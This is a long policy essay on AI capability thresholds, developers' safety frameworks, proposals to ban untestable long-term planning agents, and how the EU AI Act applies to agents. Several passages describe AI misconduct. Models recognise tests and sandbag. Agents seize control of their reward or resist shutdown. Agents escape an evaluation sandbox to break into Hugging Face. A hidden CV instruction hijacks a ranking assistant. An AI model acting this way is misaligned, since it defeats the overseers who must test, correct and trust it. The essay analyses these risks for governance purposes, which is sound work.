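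The company made less use of the time to secure its own research. Its framework already included a warning that a model with High cyber abilities and enough autonomy might get past the company's own sandboxes and monitoring. OpenAI acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring didn't cover all training runs and other uses of models with tools. It extended the monitoring and required stronger isolation only after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It may have taken other, undisclosed steps, but it could have taken these two in February.

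The warning period for Critical itself was much shorter. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached its conclusion overnight, after a few days of test results. The company paused work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and continued the rest. The formal designation followed 25 days later.

OpenAI had tested other models since February, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and rated them High. But High covers everything from a model that might be able to automate an ordinary attack to one that can almost break into well-protected systems unaided. In 2025, OpenAI removed the two levels below High, Low and Medium, because they had not affected its decisions. Removing them makes sense if nothing happened when a model reached them, but OpenAI could instead have attached a small duty to each, such as telling a safety institute.

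### Test intervals and safety margins

How early a warning needs to come depends on how fast the ability grows and how often anyone measures it. Suppose a developer measures hacking ability by the longest task its best model can complete, in hours of a skilled person's work, and sets the danger level at 40 hours. The ability doubles every four months, and the developer tests every six months, so the ability grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between tests. If the best model manages 15 hours in January, well below the danger level, the best model in July will manage about 42 hours, which is above it.

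A safety margin solves this by setting the warning level low enough that the ability can't reach the danger level before the next test. In this example, the warning level would have to be 40 ÷ 2.8, or about 14 hours. The developer also needs time to build safeguards after the warning, and its tests may understate what the model can do. All of this fits into one formula:

warning level = danger level ÷ (u × 2^((t + s)/d))

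Here t is the time between tests, s is the time needed to build safeguards, d is the doubling time, and u is the factor by which the tests may understate the ability. With a doubling time of four months, the warning levels are:

| Time between tests | Time to build safeguards | Possible understatement | Warning level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None | None | 14 hours |
| 6 months | 3 months | None | 8.4 hours |
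| 2 months | 3 months | None | 16.8 hours |
| 6 months | 3 months | 1.5-fold | 5.6 hours |

Testing every two months instead of every six doubles the warning level, so a developer that tests often can wait longer before it acts. Tests can understate a model's capabilities, which matters because outsiders may get more out of the model than its developer did. The blogger thezvi argued in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that thresholds have to allow for this, and OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do.

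The drawback of a wide margin is that, if the tests turn out to be accurate, a model that reaches 5.6 hours is still more than eleven months from the danger level. It would be reasonable to start work on safeguards at that point, but hard to justify halting development. It therefore makes sense to keep the early duties light and increase them as the ability gets closer to the danger level.

The calculation also assumes steady growth, but a developer's best model improves in jumps. A single training run could take it from below the warning level to above the danger level. The best protection against such a jump is to test a model partway through training, which OpenAI can do under its framework if its forecasts suggest a severe risk.

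### How warnings can fail

**The precursor may be unnecessary.** OpenAI identified its three skills by studying past attacks, and an AI system might not need all of them. Consistency is essential for an attacker who gets only one chance, but someone could run 200 independent copies of an agent. If each copy had a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 98%, provided that no defender reacted to the failures. The agent could therefore get in despite failing a test of consistency. The same problem affects the zones for scheming. A model might learn to conceal its mistakes because training rewarded it for doing so, without reasoning about who oversees it. Pistillo and Stix wouldn't call that scheming, since it involves no strategy, but the model would still deceive the people relying on it.

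**A test can reach its ceiling.** Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, so the test has the same limit as SaferAI's benchmarks. Astra might also have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. A developer needs a harder test ready before models master the easier one, or it will have no warning as they approach dangerous capabilities.

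**A model may deliberately underperform in tests.** This is called sandbagging, and it will make the model appear to be in a lower zone than it is. OpenAI's framework lets testers use a cautious upper estimate to account for this. That works only if they suspect sandbagging, and a system in zone 6 would by definition give them no reason to suspect it.

**New tools can suddenly make a model more capable.** In Irregular's comparison, GPT-5.2, an older model, completed 100% of the network attack challenges, while GPT-5.3-Codex completed 86%. The newer model wasn't necessarily worse at hacking, because the two may have run in different software, which can affect the results. A margin based on steady improvement doesn't account for a customer connecting better tools the day after the test. OpenAI's framework requires a new assessment when significant new features make the old one out of date,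 but the company can't retest every combination of model and tools that its customers build.

### When a company rewrites its own policy

Even a well-designed warning depends on the company's willingness to act on it. These policies are mostly voluntary, and the company that writes one can change it. OpenAI's 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic danger, although the EU code of practice still names manipulation as one of its four risks. The revision also said that OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after saying that Astra might have reached Critical, OpenAI still described the update as future work. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* notes that much of the framework dates from 2023.

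Anthropic made a more fundamental change on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. It had previously pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The new version relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

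There is a reasonable argument for the change. If one developer stops while an equally capable and less careful rival continues, the rival still builds the dangerous model a few months later, and the careful developer has less influence over how the industry handles it. Governments might also rely on a promise that a company would break under pressure, so a weaker promise that it would keep may be better.

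The objection is that the new condition removes the pledge when it is most needed, because developers are most tempted to cut corners when the race is close and none of them has a significant lead. If every company adopted the same condition, none would have to stop, even if all of them preferred a general pause. OpenAI did pause some of its training that summer and later held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so the AI policy publication Transformer went too far when it headlined its report *The end of voluntary pauses*. But the summer pause followed a break-in at another company, so it doesn't show that a developer would stop because of a test result alone.

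OpenAI's framework also allows for competition, but more narrowly, because its conditions depend on what a rival has released rather than on how close the race is. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

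Pistillo's common standard would help with part of this problem. If an outside body maintained the list of precursory capabilities, a company couldn't redefine a level that its model was about to reach. The company could still abandon the standard unless a law required it to keep following it.

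## The proposal to forbid agents that cannot be tested safely

Capability thresholds only work if developers can test a model and trust the result. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that nobody can do this safely for long-term planning agents. Cohen defines such an agent as an algorithm designed to make plans and to prefer whichever plan it expects to serve a given goal better over a long period.

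The group, which includes the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, wants governments to forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind. The argument runs as follows:

1. An agent that plans far ahead to obtain a reward benefits from stopping people who might withhold the reward or switch it off.
2. If it is capable enough, it can recognise a test and behave well until the test is over.
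3. A test realistic enough to expose it would have to give it a real chance to escape control, and it might succeed.
4. Testing therefore can't establish that such an agent is safe. Nobody has another way to establish it, so developers should not build one.

### Why a planner might protect its reward

In a September 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen reduced the first step to two claims: a very advanced agent trained by reinforcement will be good at maximising its reward, and fully maximising reward means removing threats to that reward. His longer version adds several assumptions. The agent can form theories about the world at least as well as people can, and it acts rationally when uncertain. It doesn't rule out that tampering with its reward signal would increase its reward, and it can experiment with this without losing much. A successful takeover also has to be possible.

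A hypothetical example shows why the planning period matters. Suppose an agent earns one unit of reward a day, and each day there is a 1% chance that people switch it off for good. It could instead try to take control of its reward, with a 20% chance of success. If it succeeds, nobody can interrupt it afterward. If it fails, its rewards end immediately.

| Planning period | Expected reward from cooperating | Expected reward from the attempt |
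|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 26 | 6 |
| 500 days | 99 | 100 |
| 10,000 days | 100 | 2,000 |

An agent that plans only a month ahead does better by cooperating. The two options are equal at about 500 days, and beyond that the attempt is better. If the attempt had a one in 1,000 chance of success, it would be better only for an agent planning more than 270 years ahead. The proposal therefore covers agents that are both far-sighted and very capable.

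The calculation assumes that the agent chooses its actions by expected reward, which may not be true of a trained language model. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, so a model trained to match invoices might only have learned to match them well, without choosing its actions for the sake of reward. Cohen accepts that many people would refuse a machine that gave them any experience they wanted, and he can't explain why they differ from a reward-maximiser. He still expects the assumption to hold for agents trained by reinforcement learning that are capable in many settings, because they do better if they consider every possible source of reward.

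There is some evidence that training draws models' attention to the reward process. OpenAI found that as reinforcement training for general capabilities went on, o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a task was graded or overseen. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research said that models search for files with names like "grader.py" during tests. But these models were trying to do well on their current task, which is very different from planning over years.

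Cohen has also designed an agent that should lack the incentive. It works in a sealed room, and its rewards count only until someone opens the door. It has no reason to influence the outside world, because nothing that happens there can affect its reward. However, such an agent can't deal with the outside world continuously. A purchasing agent built this way could draw up a list of payments, but a person would have to carry the list out of the room.

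### Models that recognise tests

The evidence for the second step has grown since 2024. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests and which came from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the three closed model families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

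These scores measure what models can do when asked, not whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. The records of real use also came from public sources, so they may not resemble any one company's traffic.

Other studies count how often models mention that they may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a talk, Hobbhahn reported a rate of 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning, compared with 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These are different models, so the gap can't be attributed to training alone. Apollo has reported such reasoning in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs on some tests, which shows how much the rate depends on the test.

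The trend isn't uniformly upwards. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo found stated awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The lower figure isn't reassuring, because models often recognize a test without saying so.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared the internal activity of six open models on prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and used the difference to classify other prompts. In every model, at least one layer separated tests from real conversations with a score above 0.7. But when the models answered questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that the model suspected a test. The internal signal barely predicted which answers would mention a test.

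There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Hobbhahn reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed this awareness and decreased when they added it. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested.

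Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. Researchers have shown that models can recognise tests and that this ability already distorts some results. A model would need the same ability to pass a test as part of a long-term plan to escape control, but nobody has yet shown a model doing this.

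A regulator can learn much less from a test if dangerous agents recognise it. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that a new agent is dangerous. Safe agents always pass her test, and dangerous ones fail it nine times in ten if they don't recognise it. After a pass, the chance that the agent is dangerous falls to about 1%. If a dangerous agent recognises the test four times in five and then behaves well, the chance falls only to about 8%. If it always recognises the test, the chance stays at 10%. Repeating the test won't help if the agent can recognise it by the same clue each time.

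### When the test is the danger

A developer could make the test more convincing by letting the agent believe it was acting in the real world while software blocked the effects. Cohen expects this to work until an agent sees through it. He argues that researchers might publish hundreds of papers over several years showing that the method exposes dangerous agents, but their findings would not apply to the first agent able to recognise the deception.

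This is a strong point, although recognition seems to be improving gradually, so developers who measure it can tell when a test is becoming unreliable. They still won't have a replacement, but they are less likely to keep trusting the test by mistake.

A test with no pretence has to give the agent real opportunities. Even tests that developers intend to contain can go wrong. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* recounts that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began when OpenAI's models got out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation. That evaluation wasn't testing whether the models would seize power, so the incident is evidence only that a test can cause real harm.

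One compromise is to give agents real but limited opportunities to misbehave. The firm could give its purchasing agent a real bank account containing €500 and leave the agent unwatched for a weekend. This would catch an agent that takes money whenever it can. An agent with a longer plan would leave the €500 alone and wait for access to the main account, so the argument in *Science* still applies to the long-term planners it concerns.

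### How the ban would work

Forbidding agents because they cannot be tested safely is justified only if there is no other good evidence that they are safe. One alternative to testing is a chain in which each AI system supervises a slightly stronger one. Cohen thinks this would fail if all the systems were trained by reinforcement learning, because a powerful agent that took control could give every supervisor the maximum reward as well as itself. He is more hopeful about chains of systems that imitate people.

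He accepts that some long-term planning agents would be harmless, or even "magnificent", and wants governments to relax the rules once researchers can tell which ones. Until then, the developer would bear the burden of proof. The proposed rules have three main parts:

- **A ban on development.** Developers may not build a long-term planning agent that is "dangerously capable".
- **Control of resources.** Governments strictly control what someone would need to build one, above all computing power.
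- **Mandatory reporting.** Cohen and colleagues pair the production controls with reporting duties, so that governments can prevent unlawful development.

For the reporting to be useful, developers would have to file before training starts. A regulator would need to know at least how much computing power the developer planned to use, what the training would reward, and how long the rewarded tasks would last. The regulator might also want chip suppliers and data centres to report large orders, since a developer planning to break the law is unlikely to report itself.

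She would also have to judge the agent's capability before it existed. Cohen suggests listing the abilities that would let an agent escape human control and take over infrastructure, then estimating the resources and training methods that could produce them. An agent counts as dangerously capable if it is "trained with enough resources to potentially exhibit those dangerous capabilities" (article quoted in Osogami, 2025, *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*). The word "potentially" makes this standard far stricter than a developer's threshold policy, which applies once tests suggest that a model has a dangerous ability.

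According to Osogami, training compute is the only specific criterion the article offers. Cohen gave no firm figure in the interview, but spoke of 10 to the power of "20 something", or perhaps "30 something", depending on how the next few years went. Any limit would need frequent revision. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 3 × 10²⁴ after five years to cover the same agents.

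Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people, because he expects them to act much as people do, however good the imitation becomes. The exemption could create a loophole, because he acknowledges that a model may need more than human ability to imitate people well, and that further training might bring out that ability. If a developer spent 10²⁶ operations on imitation and another 10²⁴ on reinforcement learning, a rule that counted only the reinforcement learning would miss most of the training that made the agent capable.

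### Whether today's agents would count

Language-model agents fit parts of the definition. In his interview, Cohen called language models an "unholy hybrid". He said they were technically reinforcement learners, but not very strong ones, and that most of their ability came from imitating human text. Developers have since relied more on reinforcement learning, including on long tasks that require planning and tools. An agent rewarded for finishing a large piece of software is designed to choose plans that serve a goal.

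It is less clear that the goal extends over a "long" time, since the definition gives no number. The main concern in the *Science* article is agents that plan over long periods "far more effectively than humans". A coding task that lasts a day is long by the standards of 2024 but short compared with the 500 days in the example above. An agent whose rewards end with the task has a reason to cheat on that task, but not necessarily to secure its position for years.

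The purchasing agent probably falls outside the ban, because it works through one batch of invoices at a time and nobody designed it to plan a year of purchasing. If the firm told it to minimise costs over the next five years and let it choose how, the agent would come closer to meeting the definition without any change to the model. A rule for developers might not cover this, because the firm sets the goal after training.

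OpenAI's newest model, Astra, is a harder case. OpenAI rates it Critical for cybersecurity, and a regulator would struggle to rule out that it could "potentially" escape control. The legality of developing it would then depend on whether it was a long-term planning agent, which reasonable experts could disagree about.

### Limits on autonomous operation

Osogami, a researcher at IBM, agrees that such agents could cause human extinction but thinks training compute is the wrong trigger. An agent can gain much of its planning ability while it runs, by searching through many possible actions. The computing power used at this stage is also hard to regulate, because agents can store results for later, work in parallel, or learn as they go.

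He would instead limit how many actions an agent takes before a person has to intervene. Each action must be acceptable by itself. An agent may then take up to T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. Developers or deployers would submit three things to a regulator, which for the purchasing agent might be:

- **Action space:** the agent may read mail, search purchase orders and make payments of up to €5,000.
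- **Autonomy limit:** it may make 20 payments before a person checks them.
- **Safety evidence:** records show that runs of up to 19 payments caused no serious problems.

The proposal is easier to apply to a deployed agent than a compute limit is, and it restricts how much harm the agent can do between checks even if nobody understands the agent's motives. It also leaves most current uses legal. Osogami says it would slow the growth of agents' autonomy, which he intends.

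The evidence requirement is hard to meet. An agent with 20 possible actions has about ten trillion sequences of ten actions, so testers can only sample them. Osogami also notes that agents may recognise tests, or behave well until a date when they expect to be in use. His evidence from shorter runs therefore has the same weakness that led Cohen and colleagues to propose a ban. Records of real use help, but an agent that is waiting for a better opportunity would also have a good record.

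Counting actions is also difficult. Osogami suggests counting only those that affect the outside world, such as a payment or a request to another system. But a single action might run a program that sends 10,000 emails. Several agents could also split a long task so that each stayed below its limit. He would count their actions together if they cooperate openly, but he has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

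### Limits on the degree of agency

When Chan and colleagues suggested barring highly agentic systems from some sectors in 2023, they had no scale for agency. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose one that they intend to be separate from intelligence. It has three dimensions:

- Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks.
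- Independent operation is how far it proceeds without asking people for guidance.
- Goal persistence is how far it keeps pursuing a goal after its first attempts fail.

They want to measure these characteristics from the model's internal activity, much as Heidari and colleagues measured whether a model recognizes tests. Researchers would record the activity during tasks that show more or less of each characteristic, and find the pattern that distinguishes the two kinds of task. Software could then add or subtract that pattern while the agent runs. An "agency slider" would set each characteristic between −1 and 1, and the software would keep adjusting the activity until the measurement matched the setting.

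With such a measure, a regulator could require tests at standard agency levels, set different limits for different industries, and ban any agent above a fixed ceiling. Insurers could charge more for agents with higher settings. A regulator might allow the purchasing agent high persistence in looking for a missing order but require low independence, so that it would ask the accounts team about anything unusual.

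Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that their approach still needs testing. Work by Heidari and colleagues suggests that this won't be easy. Adding their test-recognition pattern changed what several models wrote, but at some strong settings one model returned empty answers. Their measure also barely predicted what models would write on a particular prompt. A legal limit on agency would need a measurement much more closely tied to what the agent does.

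| Trigger | What the regulator measures | When it applies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Training resources, and whether the design is for long-term planning | Before training | Misses abilities added after training |
| Osogami | Consecutive actions without a person | Before deployment | One action can do a great deal |
| Boddy and Joseph | Patterns in the model's internal activity | After training and during use | Nobody has shown that the measure works |

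The three proposals could work together, and Osogami would still use training compute as one part of a wider system. Only the 2024 proposal would stop a dangerous agent from being built, which matters if the agent could escape before anyone deployed it.

### Objections and replies

Critics object that a ban would sacrifice useful systems. Cohen agrees that it would catch some harmless agents. He thinks better research could narrow the ban but doubts that anyone will separate dangerous agents from harmless ones precisely, and he doesn't want to wait for that. He counts systems that imitate people and agents confined to short tasks among the remaining alternatives. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes another, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. It could help a company understand its costs but couldn't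 pay the company's bills. Much of the commercial demand is for systems that act, so a ban would still mean losing useful systems even if these alternatives worked well.

Enforcement across borders is a more serious problem. If one country stopped, developers elsewhere could continue and might gain a military or economic advantage. Cohen suggests restricting other countries' access to the necessary hardware, or signing treaties under which they adopt similar rules and let others verify that they comply. He sees export controls and compulsory disclosure of companies' safety tests as useful interim steps. A government gains little from an agent it can't control, but that will deter only governments that believe the danger is real. Verification would also be hard, because inspectors might be able to count the chips in a data centre but couldn't determine from the count whether the developer was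 training a planner or an exempt imitator.

The strongest objection to a ban is probably that researchers may learn to assess agents without relying on how they behave. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art Evaluations* (2026) argues that evaluators need access to models' internals because models increasingly recognise tests. In several studies that Li and colleagues cite, researchers altered the internal signals linked to test recognition and changed how models behaved on safety tests. An evaluator could use this to make a model act as though it were in real use, without giving it any real opportunities.

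Progress of this kind would satisfy Cohen's condition for relaxing the rules, but much more of it is needed. Heidari and colleagues could check their measure because they knew which prompts came from tests. Nobody can check a measure of escape planning in the same way, because nobody has a set of highly capable agents known to be planning an escape. Researchers can train smaller models to hide a goal and see whether their methods find it, but they would still have to show that those methods also work on an agent capable of escaping. Cohen raises the same difficulty about tests.

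## The EU AI Act applied to agents it was not written for

A ban on agents that nobody can test safely is still a proposal, but the European Union's AI Act already requires developers to assess the most advanced general-purpose models. From December 2027, it will also require companies to assess some AI systems before selling them. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, before agents were in wide use. The Act does not define an agent, so anyone who builds or uses one has to work out which of its general rules apply.

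### Systems and models

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models. A system is a finished product, such as a hiring tool, while a model is a component that can be used in many products. An agent is a system that usually contains a model, so up to three parties have duties: the company that trained the model, the company that built the agent (its "provider"), and the organisation that uses the agent (its "deployer").

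Under the EU AI Act, the duties for a system depend on its intended use. The Act prohibits a few uses, such as harmful manipulation and some forms of social scoring. It classes others as high-risk, including use as a safety component in certain regulated products and listed uses in eight areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement. Providers have to disclose when people are interacting with an AI system or when content is AI-generated. Most other systems carry few duties.

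A model provider's duties depend on the model itself. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and inform the companies that build on it. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk partly because of its autonomy or its use of tools.

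Two groups of providers therefore have to make a serious assessment before release:

| | High-risk system | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | The provider sets up risk management, checks that the system meets the Act's requirements and registers it in an EU database | The provider notifies the EU's AI Office when it expects to cross the threshold, evaluates the model and, under the voluntary code of practice, submits a report |
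| Usual enforcer | National market surveillance authorities | The AI Office |
| Start of duties | 2 December 2027 for the eight areas, 2 August 2028 for regulated products | Already in force |

The provider of an AI system normally decides for itself whether the system is high-risk and whether it meets the requirements. It needs an outside assessor only in limited circumstances, and no authority approves a high-risk system before it goes on sale. Some deployers, mainly public bodies and companies that judge people's creditworthiness or price life and health insurance, must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it.

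### An office assistant starts screening applicants

Suppose a vendor sells an office assistant that summarises documents, drafts emails and books meetings. An employer uses it for a year without trouble. Then 200 people apply for one job, and the personnel manager connects the assistant to their applications and asks it to rank the applicants.

The Act lists selecting job applicants as a high-risk use. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), who is responsible depends largely on how the vendor described its product. If the vendor's brochures and instructions present the assistant as suitable for almost any office work and don't consistently exclude hiring, the Commission would treat hiring as an intended use. The assistant would then be high-risk from the day it went on sale, even if no employer had used it for hiring,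 and the vendor would be responsible as the provider.

A line in the terms of service doesn't protect a vendor whose advertising shows the assistant sorting CVs. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks this standard may be hard to meet, because many companies promote their general-purpose products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions.

If the vendor did exclude hiring clearly and everywhere, the employer has changed the assistant's intended purpose and becomes its provider. The employer must then manage the risks, write the technical documentation and declare that the system meets the requirements, all for a product whose workings it can't see. An amendment passed in 2026 requires the original provider to help by supplying documentation, describing known failures and giving access for testing. But this duty doesn't apply if that provider clearly specified that nobody should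 adapt its system to a high-risk use. The vendor can therefore avoid both the high-risk duties and the duty to help by excluding hiring. The employer would probably do better to buy a tool designed for hiring.

Having a recruiter make the final decision doesn't change the classification. The European Commission's draft bases it on the intended purpose, which is the same whether or not a person is involved. In *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, Angene (2026) advises employers that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences a hiring decision. An exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks might cover converting CVs to one format. It doesn't apply to systems that profile people, and ranking applicants on their personal data very probably counts as profiling.

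It is less clear how much use changes a product's purpose. A manager who pastes three CVs into the assistant once has used it for hiring, but it would be odd if that alone made her employer a provider. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibility passes along the AI value chain.

### When the assistant gains a tool

Adding a tool to an assistant matters legally if it changes what the assistant is for. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, a guide for developers, gives the example of someone connecting a document summariser to hiring records and asking it to rank applicants. The guide recommends reviewing an agent's classification whenever a team changes its purpose, its tools, its access to data or the people it affects.

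Suppose the employer buys a hiring edition of the assistant that the vendor has assessed as high-risk, and adds a tool that searches applicants' social media. If this is a "substantial modification", the employer becomes the provider of the modified system. Whether it counts as one depends partly on whether the vendor anticipated such a tool in its assessment. A tool that gives the assistant new information about applicants could affect its accuracy and fairness, whereas one that finds a free meeting room would hardly matter.

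Under the Commission's draft, an employer can't avoid the rules by splitting the work among several agents. If one agent extracts qualifications, a second scores them and a third drafts the shortlist, the draft treats all three as one system because together they influence the decision. An agent that only books interviews after a recruiter has chosen the candidates could remain outside that system if it is genuinely separate.

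### Five challenges

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the legislators pictured systems with clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and well-defined roles for the companies involved. The paper focuses on agents that are high-risk and run on a model with systemic risk. These agents have the most duties under the Act, so any gaps are likely to be wider for other agents. The study is a legal analysis and doesn't draw on enforcement cases.

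The first challenge is performance. High-risk systems must be appropriately accurate, consistent and robust, but accuracy requires a right answer, and there is no single correct ranking of 200 applicants. Robustness is more useful, though the Act mostly describes it in terms of technical faults and backups. Backups wouldn't have helped in two experiments in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine, because no component had broken. In the first, the agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. In the second, at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, a later version lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

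The Act also requires continuous risk management throughout a high-risk system's life, which suits agents better. But this requirement covers only risks the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving information. The deployer, who chooses the agent's permissions, mainly has to monitor it and keep logs.

The Act places its most demanding duties on misuse on the providers of models with systemic risk. Providers of high-risk systems must protect them against manipulation by outsiders, and the Act lists attacks to consider, such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. Gardhouse and colleagues think the list fits agents poorly, because an attacker can combine many steps that look harmless. They are probably too pessimistic about simpler attacks. White text hidden in a CV that tells the assistant to rank it first is plainly an input designed to make a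 model err, so the list covers it. The Act leaves a wider gap for deployers, who don't have to anticipate that someone might hijack their agent, even though they decide which mailboxes it reads.

The EU regulates privacy mainly through its data protection law, the GDPR, which the AI Act supplements. The Act's data rules cover the datasets used to train, validate and test a system, but an agent keeps collecting information after release. It may also use information from one setting in another. For example, the office assistant might see hospital appointments in an employee's calendar and later use them when that employee applies for a promotion. The GDPR requires an assessment of risky data processing, but this works best when someone can describe the processing in advance.

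Equity covers both who benefits from agents and whom they treat unfairly. The Act relies mostly on voluntary measures to spread the benefits, but it has stricter rules on unfair treatment, which is a known risk in hiring. Amazon, for example, abandoned a recruitment tool that had marked down CVs mentioning women's activities. Providers of high-risk systems must check their data for bias. But a private employer can use an assistant to rank 200 applicants without first assessing the effects on their fundamental rights, while a public body would have to make that assessment.

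The provider must design a high-risk system so that human overseers can understand it, override it and stop it in a "safe state". This is hard when an agent has just sent 150 rejection emails, because stopping it doesn't undo them. Gardhouse and colleagues also find that deployers must appoint competent overseers but have no clear duty to adopt the oversight measures that the provider designed. This reading is open to challenge because deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, which can include those measures.

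### How much other law covers

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, are more positive about existing law. They think legislators deliberately left "agent" undefined because they wanted wording that would outlast particular designs. An agent meets every part of the Act's definition of an AI system, which mentions "varying levels of autonomy" and outputs that influence physical or virtual environments. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* also states that the existing definitions cover agents, though it calls the Commission's regulatory thinking about them "only preliminary".

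Nannini and colleagues also point out that the Act is one of many laws that can apply to an agent. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions about people, which matters for the employer if nobody reviews the rankings. The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of digital products, the Digital Services Act covers online platforms, and a revised directive covers liability for defective products. An agent that does several jobs can fall under most of these laws at once.

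They sort agents into nine categories and show which laws apply to the actions of each. The purchasing agent fits their description of finance agents almost exactly. They list the GDPR as applying to finance agents, but class these agents as high-risk only if they also assess creditworthiness. So the AI Act wouldn't require a high-risk assessment before the firm gave the purchasing agent payment rights, even though those rights increased the expected loss tenfold in the earlier example.

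Despite their optimism, Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. The two papers therefore differ less than their emphasis suggests. Nannini and colleagues show that the law applies to agents, while Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that complying with it would prevent the harm.

### Uses that nobody can list

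Assessing a system before release is easiest when someone can list its uses. The maker of software that reads X-rays knows who will use it and for what, but the vendor of the office assistant doesn't. With ten tools, the assistant can use any of 1,023 combinations on a task, and an eleventh tool raises the number to 2,047. It can also use the same combination for many purposes, such as summarising a lunch menu or a job application.

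Companies struggle to classify AI systems under the Act even when they know how the systems will be used. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 uses of AI in which experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40%. The study dates from March 2023, before the Act was final, so the share may be lower now. A general assistant lacks even the defined use that each of these 106 cases had.

Nannini and colleagues recommend that a provider start with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The first three are feasible because tools and connections are finite. The affected people are much harder to list. The inventory would record that an assistant can open files and send emails, but not that someone will later use it to reject job applicants.

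The usual remedy is to narrow what the agent may do. The vendor could block access to recruitment software, or the employer could deny the assistant access to the folder of job applications. An agent with fewer permissions has fewer possible uses, so an assessor can test a larger share of them. Narrowing also supports a vendor's claim that hiring isn't an intended use.

Restricting the agent makes it less useful, often for harmless tasks. Suppose employees make 1,000 requests a month, and 100 of them need the personnel department's mailbox. Of these, 30 concern applicants and 70 concern matters such as holiday dates. Closing the mailbox to the assistant blocks the 70 requests along with the 30 about applicants. Even then, a manager can still paste a CV into the assistant.

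Approval checkpoints preserve more of the agent's usefulness. The software around a model can include them to limit the agent's autonomy (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government). But if the assistant takes 400 outgoing actions a month and each approval takes two minutes, staff spend more than 13 hours a month on approvals. The employer can take the assistant out of the high-risk class by removing the hiring use, but adding approvals doesn't change the legal classification because the intended purpose stays the same.

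### The position in December 2026

Companies still have little official guidance on agents. The European Commission published draft guidance on high-risk systems on 19 May 2026, but the only point specific to agents in its general rules is that linked agents count as one system if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

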